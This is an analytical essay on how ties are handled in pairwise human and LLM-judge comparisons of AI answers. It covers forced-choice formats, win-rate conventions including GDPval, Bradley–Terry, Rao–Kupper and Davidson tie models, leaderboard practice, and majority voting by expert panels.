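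A tie rate is hard to interpret without some measure of agreement or consistency. Judges on MT-Bench called ties less often than people tasting identical potato chips, but they agreed on the winner much more often than they would have by chance, so their preferences had some real basis.

To create a similar baseline for assistant answers, researchers would have to reword an answer without changing its content or clarity, because a judge would immediately recognise two copies of the same text. They could then see how often experts still name a winner. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using identical samples to identify and remove people who avoid the "no preference" option. But most people state a preference between identical samples, so removing them all could leave a small and unusual group of judges.

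### Why forced choice hides the tie share

Suppose that 100 physicians have to choose A or B, and that 60 choose A. We might want to know how many would have called a tie if they could. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that the votes can't tell us. If the true tie share is u, the same 60/40 result fits

A = 0.6 × (1 − u), tie = u, B = 0.4 × (1 − u)

for any u from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

| A | Tie | B | Forced-choice result |
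|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 60/40 |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 60/40 |
| 6% | 90% | 4% | 60/40 |

The formula assumes that the forced votes show only how people with a preference divide. This would be true if the physicians who wanted to call a tie dropped out, or if they also split 60/40. Collecting more votes wouldn't show which of the three rows is right, because a 60/40 split among a million physicians would fit all three.

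In practice, people who see no winner might choose in some other way. The researchers also consider a version in which each of them picks A with probability a, so that

share choosing A = true share for A + a × tie share

If physicians who see a tie must pick an answer and do so by tossing a fair coin, a 60/40 vote for A could come from 35% who prefer A, 50% who see a tie and 15% who prefer B. The share who see a tie could be anything from 0% to 80%. These physicians may instead have a habit, such as picking the longer answer. Suppose 25% of physicians prefer A, 25% prefer B and 50% see a tie, but 70% of those who see a tie pick A because it is longer. A then gets 25% + 35% = 60% of the votes, even though physicians with a real preference are evenly divided.

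Both proofs assume that researchers have only the A and B labels. Confidence ratings or repeated verdicts might help, but only with further assumptions about how people behave when they see no winner. A better statistical method alone can't solve the problem.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 comparisons. When they randomly changed each tie into A or B, their method's estimate of the tie share stayed about ten percentage points too low. When they kept the ties, this error disappeared. The simulation illustrates the proof, but it uses artificial judges, so it isn't evidence about how physicians would choose. BayesJudge also uses one label for ties, ambiguity and "effective equivalence", so even when ties are allowed, its estimate can't show which of these the judges meant.

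In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about raters who find more than one label reasonable. They ask raters to mark every label that could apply, so in an A-or-B comparison a rater could mark A, B or both. Forced choice doesn't reveal how many raters would give each of these responses unless the task has a separate option for each. A tie button could serve as the option for "both" if raters were told to press it whenever both verdicts were reasonable, but they are usually asked whether the answers are about equal.

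The missing information can change which LLM judge seems best. Mistral Small ranked first of eight models at judging whether comments were toxic when the researchers compared the models with people's full sets of reasonable labels, but seventh under forced choice.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice can still be the better format, because even a slight preference is informative. Suppose answer B is a little clearer than answer A, but 100 physicians all consider the difference too small to count. With a tie option, they might all call it a tie. If they have to choose, perhaps 60 will pick B, which is weak but useful evidence that B is better. The 95% interval for B's share would be about 50% to 69%. This is why Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to follow even a slight preference.

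*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* reports an experiment in which crowdworkers' judgments were of higher quality under forced choice than with a tie option, and both kinds of comparison were better than separate grades. The researchers suggest that a tie option makes the task harder because judges must first decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, and then which answer it favours. They recommend caution when collecting ties from crowdworkers, but don't reject ties altogether.

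A tie option also lets judges avoid difficult comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of image preferences, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But the study had only five annotators, so the pattern could be due to chance. And if the consensus is rarely a tie, annotators who call many ties will tend to match it less often, however carefully they look at the images.

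Forced choice does not make judges work harder. ASTM, a standards organisation, says in its guidance on preference tests that people under forced choice must pick a sample even if they pick at random. A tired judge can also pick at random between two long answers. When ties are allowed, researchers can at least notice a judge who calls almost every pair a tie, but random choices between A and B look like ordinary verdicts.

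*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows that some ties hide real differences, but it doesn't show that ties should be forbidden. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where one was better by the reference standard. When it compared the answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was correct about 78.5% of the time. It was also allowed to call a tie in the direct comparison, so the improvement came from seeing the answers together. Because one answer in every pair was better by the standard, the result can't show whether GPT-5 would choose winners between equally good answers.

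Forced choice can also make people's preferences seem more complete than they are. Regenwetter and colleagues (2010) note that people can't express indifference in this format. The resulting data therefore can't show that experts always have a preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that annotation guidelines for training data typically excluded ties, and suggests that this has probably made human preferences look more like the Bradley–Terry model, which has no outcome for a tie.

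There is still no agreement about whether to allow ties. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the "no preference" option controversial. In its simulations, the option made estimates more precise but also made differences seem smaller than they were, because the researchers counted each tie as half a vote for each side. That error depends partly on how ties are scored, so it isn't a reason to forbid them in every study.

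The experiments also never had the same experts judge the same long professional answers with and without a tie option, which is the comparison that matters most here. Until someone does this, the choice of format should depend on what the labels are for. Forced choice may be enough if researchers only want to know which of two models people lean towards on average, but to record the right label for one pair of medical answers, they need to know whether the physicians thought either answer was better.

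Researchers can also collect both ties and forced choices. A judge could first choose A, B or tie, and those who chose a tie could then say which answer they would pick if they had to, and why they hesitated. *SAM Audio* (2025) used a somewhat similar method to compare audio systems, with separate ratings and a preference question to break ties. Agreement improved when the researchers added the tie-breaker, and the average gap between ratings grew by about 0.15 points. People may have listened more closely, or they may have adjusted their ratings to fit the preference they had to state. The full set of questions took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a simple comparison. For a physician who has already spent an hour reading two answers, two more questions would add very little time.

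## How do ties enter win rates and model rankings?

A win rate turns many verdicts into one number, so whoever calculates it has to decide what a tie is worth. Suppose experts compare model X with model Y on 100 pairs of answers, and X wins 40, ties 30 and loses 30. Four common conventions put X's score anywhere from 40% to 70%:

| Convention | Calculation | X's score | Score if wins and losses were equal (35 each) | Possible headline |
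|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins alone | 40/100 | 40% | 35% | X wins fewer than half of comparisons |
| Wins plus ties | (40 + 30)/100 | 70% | 65% | X matches or beats Y 70% of the time |
| Half credit | (40 + 15)/100 | 55% | 50% | X is slightly ahead |
| Ties dropped | 40/70 | 57% | 50% | X wins most of the decided comparisons |

All four headlines are true, but 50% means two models are evenly matched only when ties get half credit or are dropped. Many readers will assume it always means that. Y's maker could also announce that Y matches or beats X in 60% of comparisons, so both companies could advertise a majority.

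X's lead is also uncertain. It won 40 of the 70 decisive verdicts, and the 95% interval for that win rate is about 45% to 68%, so the two models could easily be equally good.

The convention for counting ties can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a third model, Z, also faces Y on 100 pairs and wins 54, ties 3 and loses 43. Z ranks above X if only wins count (54% to 40%) or if a tie counts as half a win (55.5% to 55%), but X ranks above Z if ties count as wins (70% to 57%) or are dropped (57% to 56%).

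The best way to count ties depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to replace model Y with a cheaper model X mainly needs to know how often X's answers would be worse, so wins plus ties is a sensible measure. If X costs more, the hospital should look at how often X's answers are better.

### GDPval under different conventions

GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's work with a human's, shows how much the treatment of ties matters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives results for three models under three conventions for counting ties. The rows in italics are calculated from those results.

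| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| *Ties* | *3.3%* | *21.1%* | *14.1%* |
| *Losses* | *61.2%* | *29.1%* | *25.9%* |
| Wins plus ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| *Half credit* | *37.2%* | *60.4%* | *67.1%* |
| *Ties dropped* | *36.7%* | *63.1%* | *69.8%* |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

OpenAI led with GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9% rate of wins plus ties, writing that the model "beats or ties top industry professionals". It beat them outright in just under half of the comparisons. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, charts the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

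On their conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues describe several models as above a "50% parity line" and give the top model's score as roughly 74%, counting wins plus ties. On that measure, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 50% plus half its tie rate, so parity is about 61% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 57% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both models won far more often than they lost, so the claim that they outperformed the professionals on these tasks holds up, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's margin over parity is about 10 points instead of 21.

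Ties also account for much of the apparent progress between models. Wins plus ties rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 18 of those points came from ties. From GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Pro, wins plus ties rose by only 3 points, although clear wins rose by 10, because wins replaced many of the ties.

GPT-5 had so few ties that two graders could have had tie disputes on at most about 7% of its comparisons. If they agreed about GPT-5 roughly as often as they did about the other models, most of their disagreements about it must have been reversals.

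OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports only the combined rate of wins and ties: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it would be level with the professionals only if about 70% were ties. That is very unlikely, but the size of its lead is unknown. GPT-5.5 Pro had a slightly lower combined rate, 82.3%, but could still have had more clear wins than GPT-5.5.

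More recent announcements have moved away from this measure. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score. GDPval-AA compares models with one another and rates them on a scale from chess, so it doesn't give the share of tasks on which a model matches a professional.

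### From verdicts to strengths

A win rate depends on the opponent. Beating a weak model 60% of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one 45% of the time, so rankings of many models need a way to allow for who played whom. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each model a positive strength, π. The probability that X beats Y is X's share of their combined strength:

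P(X beats Y) = π_X / (π_X + π_Y)

If X is twice as strong as Y, X should win two-thirds of the time. The formula for reward models expresses the same relationship using the logarithms of the strengths, as in Agresti (1992).

The strengths also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If X is twice as strong as Y, and Y is 1.5 times as strong as Z, then X should be three times as strong as Z and beat it 75% of the time. With many models, such predictions will conflict with some of the results. The usual fitting method adjusts the strengths until each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

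Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, on which chess players are rated:

Lead in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(π_X / π_Y)

A tenfold ratio is a lead of 400 points, and a ratio of 1.33 is a lead of 50.

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so an analyst has to remove ties or convert them into wins and losses. Removing them leaves X with 40 wins and 30 losses against Y, a strength ratio of 40/30, or 1.33, and a lead of 50 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives a ratio of 55/45, or 1.22, and a lead of 35 Elo points.

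### Giving ties their own probability

Two statistical models add the missing outcome. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published theirs in 1967. It adds a threshold, θ, which *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) explains as a judge's inability to discriminate between two items. As with Luce's just noticeable difference, the judge names a winner only if the perceived gap is large enough, but here the perception includes some random error. The probabilities are:

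P(X wins) = π_X / (π_X + θπ_Y)

P(Y wins) = π_Y / (π_Y + θπ_X)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_Xπ_Y / [(π_X + θπ_Y)(π_Y + θπ_X)]

When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. A larger θ makes both models' wins rarer and ties more common.

Let r be the strength ratio π_X/π_Y. In the record of 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, X wins 40% of the comparisons, so r/(r + θ) = 0.4 and θ = 1.5r. Y wins 30%, so 1/(1 + θr) = 0.3 and θr = 2.33. Substituting 1.5r for θ in the second equation gives r² = 1.56, so r is 1.25 and θ is 1.87.

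*The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023) points out that the tie formula is complicated and that Davidson's model has a simpler one. R. R. Davidson's model, from 1970, gives all three outcomes the same denominator:

P(X wins) = π_X / (π_X + π_Y + ν√(π_Xπ_Y))

P(Y wins) = π_Y / (π_X + π_Y + ν√(π_Xπ_Y))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Xπ_Y) / (π_X + π_Y + ν√(π_Xπ_Y))

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. For any given ν, a tie is most likely when the models are equally strong, which is also true of Rao–Kupper for any given θ. *Paired comparisons with ties* writes the same relationship in a form that is easy to apply:

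P(tie) = ν × √(P(X wins) × P(Y wins))

For the record, ν = 0.30/√(0.40 × 0.30), which is 0.87. The strength ratio is just wins divided by losses, 40/30, or 1.33.

| Treatment of ties | Strength ratio | Tie parameter | X's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit in Bradley–Terry | 1.22 | None | 35 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.25 | θ = 1.87 | 38 |
| Davidson | 1.33 | ν = 0.87 | 50 |

Davidson's model gives the same ratio as dropping ties here only because the example has two models. With more models and a shared ν, ties help to determine the strengths. In an extreme case, one model might win 2 comparisons against another, tie 98 and lose none. If the ties are dropped, the first model has won every remaining comparison, so its estimated lead is infinite. If data from the other models in the ranking have already fixed ν at 0.87, Davidson's model gives a lead of about 10 points, because so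 many ties are strong evidence that the two models are close in strength.

Counting each tie as half a win would give a lead of 7 points. In general, this narrows the gap between two models without changing which one leads. If every model meets every other equally often, half credit and Davidson's model always rank the models in the same order.

### Which model fits better?

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both reproduce the 40/30/30 record exactly, so it can't be used to tell which is right. They differ on what would happen if the judges had to choose. Setting θ to 1 in Rao–Kupper gives X about 55.5% of the votes, because judges who would have called a tie lean only slightly towards X. Setting ν to 0 in Davidson gives X 57.1%, because those judges split in the same proportions as everyone else. Detecting so small a difference would take thousands of verdicts.

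GDPval's "no ties" figures may provide such a test. OpenAI doesn't explain how it obtained them, but they don't match the scores from dropping ties. If they come from graders who had to choose a winner, they can be compared with each model's prediction from the wins, ties and losses:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported "no ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
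| Rao–Kupper prediction | 37.1% | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| Davidson prediction | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

Rao–Kupper is within 0.2 points in every case, while Davidson's model is about 2 points too high for both versions of GPT-5.2. This suggests that graders who called a tie had little preference either way, as they would if the gap between the answers were below a threshold. Half credit for ties also comes within a point in each case, so the figures are much stronger evidence against dropping ties than for Rao–Kupper in particular. If OpenAI calculated the "no ties" row from the other figures, that row isn't evidence about graders.

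The two models also disagree about how quickly ties should disappear as one model pulls ahead. With the parameters from the 40/30/30 record, they predict these tie rates:

| Gap in Elo points | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 28% | 29% |
| 200 | 23% | 27% |
| 400 | 11% | 20% |

Ties become only slightly rarer as the rating gap between two AI models grows from 0 to 100 points. Someone who looked only at closely matched AI models could therefore find no relationship between ties and closeness, even if one of these statistical models of ties were exactly right.

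### Do ties show that two models are close?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) that ties have more to do with the request than with the models. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 of 17 models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties.

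Their first experiment tested what happens when a rating system ignores ties. Under Elo, each vote changes a model's rating by

K × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets the size of the changes. A model with a 100-point lead has an expected result of 0.64. If K is 32, it gains about 12 points for a win, loses 20 for a loss and loses 4 for a tie. The other model's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a tie always brings them closer together.

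The researchers went through the votes in order and predicted each one from the current ratings before using it to update them. They predicted a tie whenever the two models' expected results were close enough. They tested Elo and three other rating systems this way, with and without updates after ties, and included ties when measuring accuracy either way.

Ignoring ties improved predictions slightly:

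| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are relative, and the absolute changes in accuracy are small. Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% on the search data and from 47.0% to 47.5% on the image data. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer updates.

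Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly don't indicate that two models are equal. But giving each model half credit for a tie makes gaps look smaller than the wins and losses imply, as when it reduced X's lead from 50 points to 35, and ignoring ties removes this effect. The experiment therefore shows only that pulling ratings together after every tie makes predictions worse, not that ties contain no information about how close two models are.

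The results for TrueSkill support this reading. TrueSkill has a built-in threshold for ties, much like Rao–Kupper, and it gained the least from ignoring them. Its accuracy on the search data rose only from 46.86% to 46.90%. The researchers suggest that Elo gained most because it doesn't track how uncertain each rating is. That explanation and the compression explanation could both be right, and testing Davidson's model or Rao–Kupper would help to distinguish between them.

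In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on requests rated 0 for difficulty as on other requests, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other requests produced ties, about 48% of the easiest would. This makes sense because almost any model can answer a very easy question, and models have less room to differ when a question has one correct answer. Most other ratings made no clear difference, although the most subjective requests produced fewer ties.

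Votes that both answers were bad may have hidden part of the effect of difficulty. The study has only three outcomes, so it must have either omitted these votes or counted them as ties. If it counted them as ties, very hard requests could also produce many ties because both models fail.

The researchers also sorted the 106,000 text comparisons by the gap between the models' ratings. The tie rate was nearly flat until the widest tenth of gaps, where ties were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely. They take this as evidence that closeness has little to do with ties, but statistical models of ties predict a similar pattern. In Davidson's model, a 200-point gap makes ties only about a tenth less likely than between equally rated models. The Rao–Kupper model predicts a drop of a quarter at 200 points, so it would fit the results only if most of the gaps were smaller. The study groups the gaps by percentile,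 not by size in points. In an example LMArena published from its July 2025 data, first and tenth place were only 63 points apart.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that the median tie rate in Chatbot Arena was nearly twice as high among pairs of models that won about equally often. It grouped pairs by the votes between the two models, which may be a better guide to how close they are than ratings based on many different opponents.

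GDPval provides some support for the opposite view. GPT-5 lost 1.72 times as often as it won, and GPT-5.2 Thinking won 1.71 times as often as it lost, so both models were about equally far from the professionals, in opposite directions. Their tie rates were 3.3% and 21.1%, but would have been almost the same if closeness alone determined ties. The graders or their instructions may have changed between the two tests, or GPT-5.2's work may have met every requirement more often, leaving graders little to separate it from the human's. Either way, a tie parameter estimated from one set of comparisons may not apply to another.

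A tie on one request also doesn't measure a model's average strength. If two assistants both correctly convert miles to kilometres, their answers are equally good, but the tie is poor evidence that they would be equally good at planning care after surgery. A ranking could account for this by giving easy requests a higher tie parameter, so that ties on hard requests would count as stronger evidence that two models are similarly strong. Tang and colleagues likewise recommend that rating systems take the request into account.

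### What public leaderboards do

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, originally gave ties and "both bad" votes the same score. *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the website Hugging Face, quotes code that counts each as 0.5. One user suggested counting a "both bad" vote as a loss by both models to an imaginary perfect AI and publishing that AI's rating too. The gap between its rating and the best real model's would indicate how often answers were still unacceptable, although voters would differ in what they considered bad.

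Tang and colleagues describe a similar method in Arena's version of Bradley–Terry, which treated each tie as both a win and a loss. Arena's current documentation is less clear about ties. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the code behind all of the site's leaderboards and describes a Bradley–Terry model, with an extension that can adjust for features such as an answer's style, but it mentions no separate model for ties. Arena's *FAQ* says votes contribute to a Bradley–Terry rating, but it doesn't mention ties or votes that both answers are bad. According to an Arena help page (2026), leaderboards rank models "by how often they are preferred", which doesn't specify what happens when a voter prefers neither.

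In its rankings, Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of possible ranks overlap. Each range runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have, given the uncertainty in the ratings. Two models could be tied in this way even if no voter ever called their answers a tie.

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of ties by counting only decisive votes. On TTS Arena, which compares computer-generated speech, every vote that counts is a win for one model over another, according to the site's *Ranking*.

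Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 Elo points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The ratings come from blind pairwise comparisons, and each has a margin of error of about 25 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported as notable that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the test.

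For the 40/30/30 record, the choice between half credit and Davidson's model moved X's lead by 15 points, more than the 10 points between first and third place on GDPval-AA. Counting ties differently wouldn't necessarily reorder those three models, since it would stretch or shrink all the gaps together. But it does change how large a lead appears, and the published margins of error don't include that effect. More comparisons would reduce the 25-point margin of error, but the two methods' estimates of 35 and 50 points would remain just as far apart.

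## When does a majority vote of experts find the better answer?

Win rates are calculated from labels on individual pairs of answers, and when several experts judge a pair, they usually decide its label by vote. Voting works well when one answer really is better and each expert is more likely than not to recognize it. When experts disagree because they want different things from an answer, a vote can at best show which preference is more common, and a small panel often gets even that wrong.

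### The jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge chooses the correct one with the same probability, p, which is above one half. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows. With three judges, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

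P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of eleven 92%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time, and larger panels do even worse.

Judges who vote in secret may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. For example, if a popular textbook gives an outdated schedule of blood tests, physicians who learned from it may all prefer the wrong answer.

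Suppose that five pairs in six are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 80% of the time. The sixth contains something misleading, and each judge is right about it only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but voting helps much less:

| Number of judges | All pairs equally hard | One pair in six is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
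| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83% |

On the misleading pairs, a panel of eleven judges picks the better answer only about 1% of the time, so adding judges makes the wrong label look more certain.

Factual errors in long answers can put judges in this position. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and GPT-5 searched the same answers. Medical experts then ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. Measured against labels that included these rulings, an individual annotator found only 21% of the errors, though the labels confirmed 87% of the errors that annotators marked.

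If three such annotators missed errors independently, a majority of them would find an error only 11% of the time, but at least one would find it 51% of the time. In practice they probably miss many of the same errors, which would bring both figures closer to the 21% for a single annotator. Either way, a vote would usually overrule the one annotator who had noticed the error.

Even when the annotators all agreed, the medical experts often judged them wrong. In 389 of the 834 sections, GPT-5 suspected an error and none of the annotators did. The experts found errors in about 703 of the 834 sections, so they must have confirmed at least 258 of those 389 suspicions. But the experts had read GPT-5's comments before making their final judgments, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing but incorrect comment could have swayed them.

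### Giving more reliable judges more weight

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that all judges are equally likely to be right. Suppose a bariatric surgeon is right about pairs like the surgery pair 80% of the time, and two general practitioners are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only 74% of the time, so a hospital would do better to ask the surgeon alone.

Researchers could weight each judge's verdicts by the judge's reliability, but measuring reliability normally requires pairs with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without known answers. They were working on patient records, where observers may record different responses for the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

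Their model gives every pair a hidden true label and every judge an error matrix. With three labels, the matrix has nine entries, one for each combination of true label and verdict. One judge may call a tie on 30% of the pairs where A is truly better, and another on only 5%. For a given set of verdicts y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

π_k × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

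Here π_k is the share of all pairs whose true label is k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that judge 1 gives verdict y₁ when the true label is k. Suppose the surgeon chooses B, both general practitioners choose A, and ties are impossible. If A and B are equally common, the product of the θ terms is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128 for B and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072 for A. B therefore has a 64% chance of being correct, even though it lost the vote.

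An analyst can estimate the error matrices by taking provisional labels from the votes, calculating how often each judge departs from them, and using those error rates to recalculate the labels. The analyst repeats the last two steps until the labels and error rates stop changing much. This works only if each judge has rated enough pairs to show a pattern of errors. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the method often estimates an error probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that judges are right more often than not.

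If a surgeon is right but colleagues all make the same mistake, the method treats the surgeon as unreliable and gives the surgeon's judgments less weight, because its estimates start from what most judges say. It also treats judges with unusual priorities as error-prone, such as the few physicians on a panel who consistently prefer the clearer answer when most prefer the fuller one. Pullin and colleagues describe the goal as estimating each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", which is a serious restriction when the items are pairs of long answers.

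### Which pairs have a correct label?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the existence of a correct answer the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems. That answer has to exist before the vote and independently of it, and judgments of taste may have no such answer.

Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale. At one end is manifest content, such as the length of a video, where a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. In the middle is latent pattern content, which guidelines can define but which still leaves room for reasonable disagreement, as when an image is unclear. At the other end is latent projective content, where people must draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. One pair of long answers can raise questions from every part of this scale:

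| Question about the surgery pair | Is there a correct answer? | What a vote of physicians can show |
|---|---|---|
| Whose second-year schedule matches the guideline? | Yes, and anyone can look it up | Probably the right answer, though looking it up is safer |
| Would more frequent tests prevent harm? | Yes, but the evidence may not settle it | The physicians' best guess |
| Is the fuller list worth the loss of clarity? | Only after someone has set a standard | How common each priority is among physicians |
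| Which answer is more pleasant to read? | Probably not | Which style more of them like |

If the evidence about frequent testing is inconclusive, even a very large panel can be wrong, because all its members depend on that evidence.

An organisation can create a correct answer by setting a standard in advance, such as a rule that any answer with a wrong fact loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that, for moral questions, a standard a society has already constructed would be enough for a jury theorem to apply. It adds that the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. For example, voters choosing a president may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The question "Which answer is better?" is similarly ambiguous.

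Making a question clearer does not remove all disagreement among experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) replicated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and labelled the texts themselves. They agreed more after clarifying a vague set of coding rules. But the texts they disagreed on also tended to divide crowdworkers and language models, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. The researchers argue that some cases have no ground truth.

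*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, on weaker evidence, about disagreements that remained after a pilot round and a revision of the guidelines. Five annotators gave five different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper interprets as a sign that the guidelines were clear. But even five people choosing at random among five labels would all choose differently only about 4% of the time.

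### Three experts and three labels

When a tie is one of the labels, a small panel can easily miss even the most common verdict. Suppose that if every qualified physician judged a pair, 45% would choose A, 20% would call a tie and 35% would choose B. Three physicians drawn at random produce a majority for A if two or three of them choose it:

0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55 = 0.43

The same calculation gives 28% for B and 10% for a tie. In the remaining 19% of cases, the physicians give three different verdicts, so there is no majority.

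If a second team draws its own three physicians for the same pair, the two panels return the same majority label only 27% of the time. They name opposite winners 24% of the time. In another 15%, one panel's majority calls a tie and the other's names a winner, and in the remaining 34%, at least one panel has no majority. A dataset would record either panel's label the same way as a label that every physician in the country agreed on.

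Larger panels don't solve this if a majority has to be more than half:

| Physicians on the panel | Majority for A | Majority for B | Majority for a tie | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 28% | 10% | 19% |
| 11 | 37% | 15% | 1% | 47% |
| 101 | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 84% |

Since only 45% of all physicians prefer A, a panel that represents them accurately has no majority label. Researchers can instead use the plurality label, which is the most common verdict even if it falls short of half. With 101 physicians, A is the most common verdict about 86% of the time, and with 1,001 it almost always is.

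A large enough panel would therefore settle the label as A, but it would also give a more precise estimate of the share of physicians who prefer B, here 35%. If they prefer B because they value completeness more than clarity, being outvoted is no reason to think they are mistaken.

Jury theorems also cover three or more labels, but they can't be used to determine which label is correct here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plurality of a large panel chooses the correct label if each judge is more likely to choose it than any other single label. The votes fit this condition if A is correct, because A received 45% and the other two labels received 20% and 35%.

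Another theorem applies to ordered grades and uses the median, which is the middle verdict when all verdicts are ordered from A through tie to B. In this population, the median verdict is a tie. The theorem requires the share of correct verdicts to exceed the difference between the shares that err in each direction. If the correct label is a tie, 20% of verdicts are correct and the difference is 45 − 35 = 10 points, so the votes fit this condition too. The same votes would therefore support A under the earlier theorem and a tie under this one.

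### When two pools vote on the same pairs

A label can also depend on who votes. *Whose Gold?* compares MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. Each group gave two verdicts per pair of answers, so a group has a majority only when both people agree. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, slightly more often than judges in the other studies of disagreement.

To avoid breaking ties between judges, the main analysis uses the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. On 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, the experts chose one answer and the crowdworkers chose the other. On the remaining 14.4%, usually one group called a tie and the other named a winner.

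The paper makes the same comparison on MT-Bench, between the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were knowledgeable, so hiring experts doesn't guarantee that two teams will produce the same labels.

These differences don't all come from the choice of pool, because two panels from the same pool can each be unanimous and still disagree. Two panels of two physicians each, drawn from the 45/20/35 population, would give different labels 57% of the time when both were unanimous. Most pairs in MultiPref are probably less divisive than that, but some of the 23.6% must be due to chance. To isolate the effect of the pool, researchers would have to compare two panels of experts on the same pairs.

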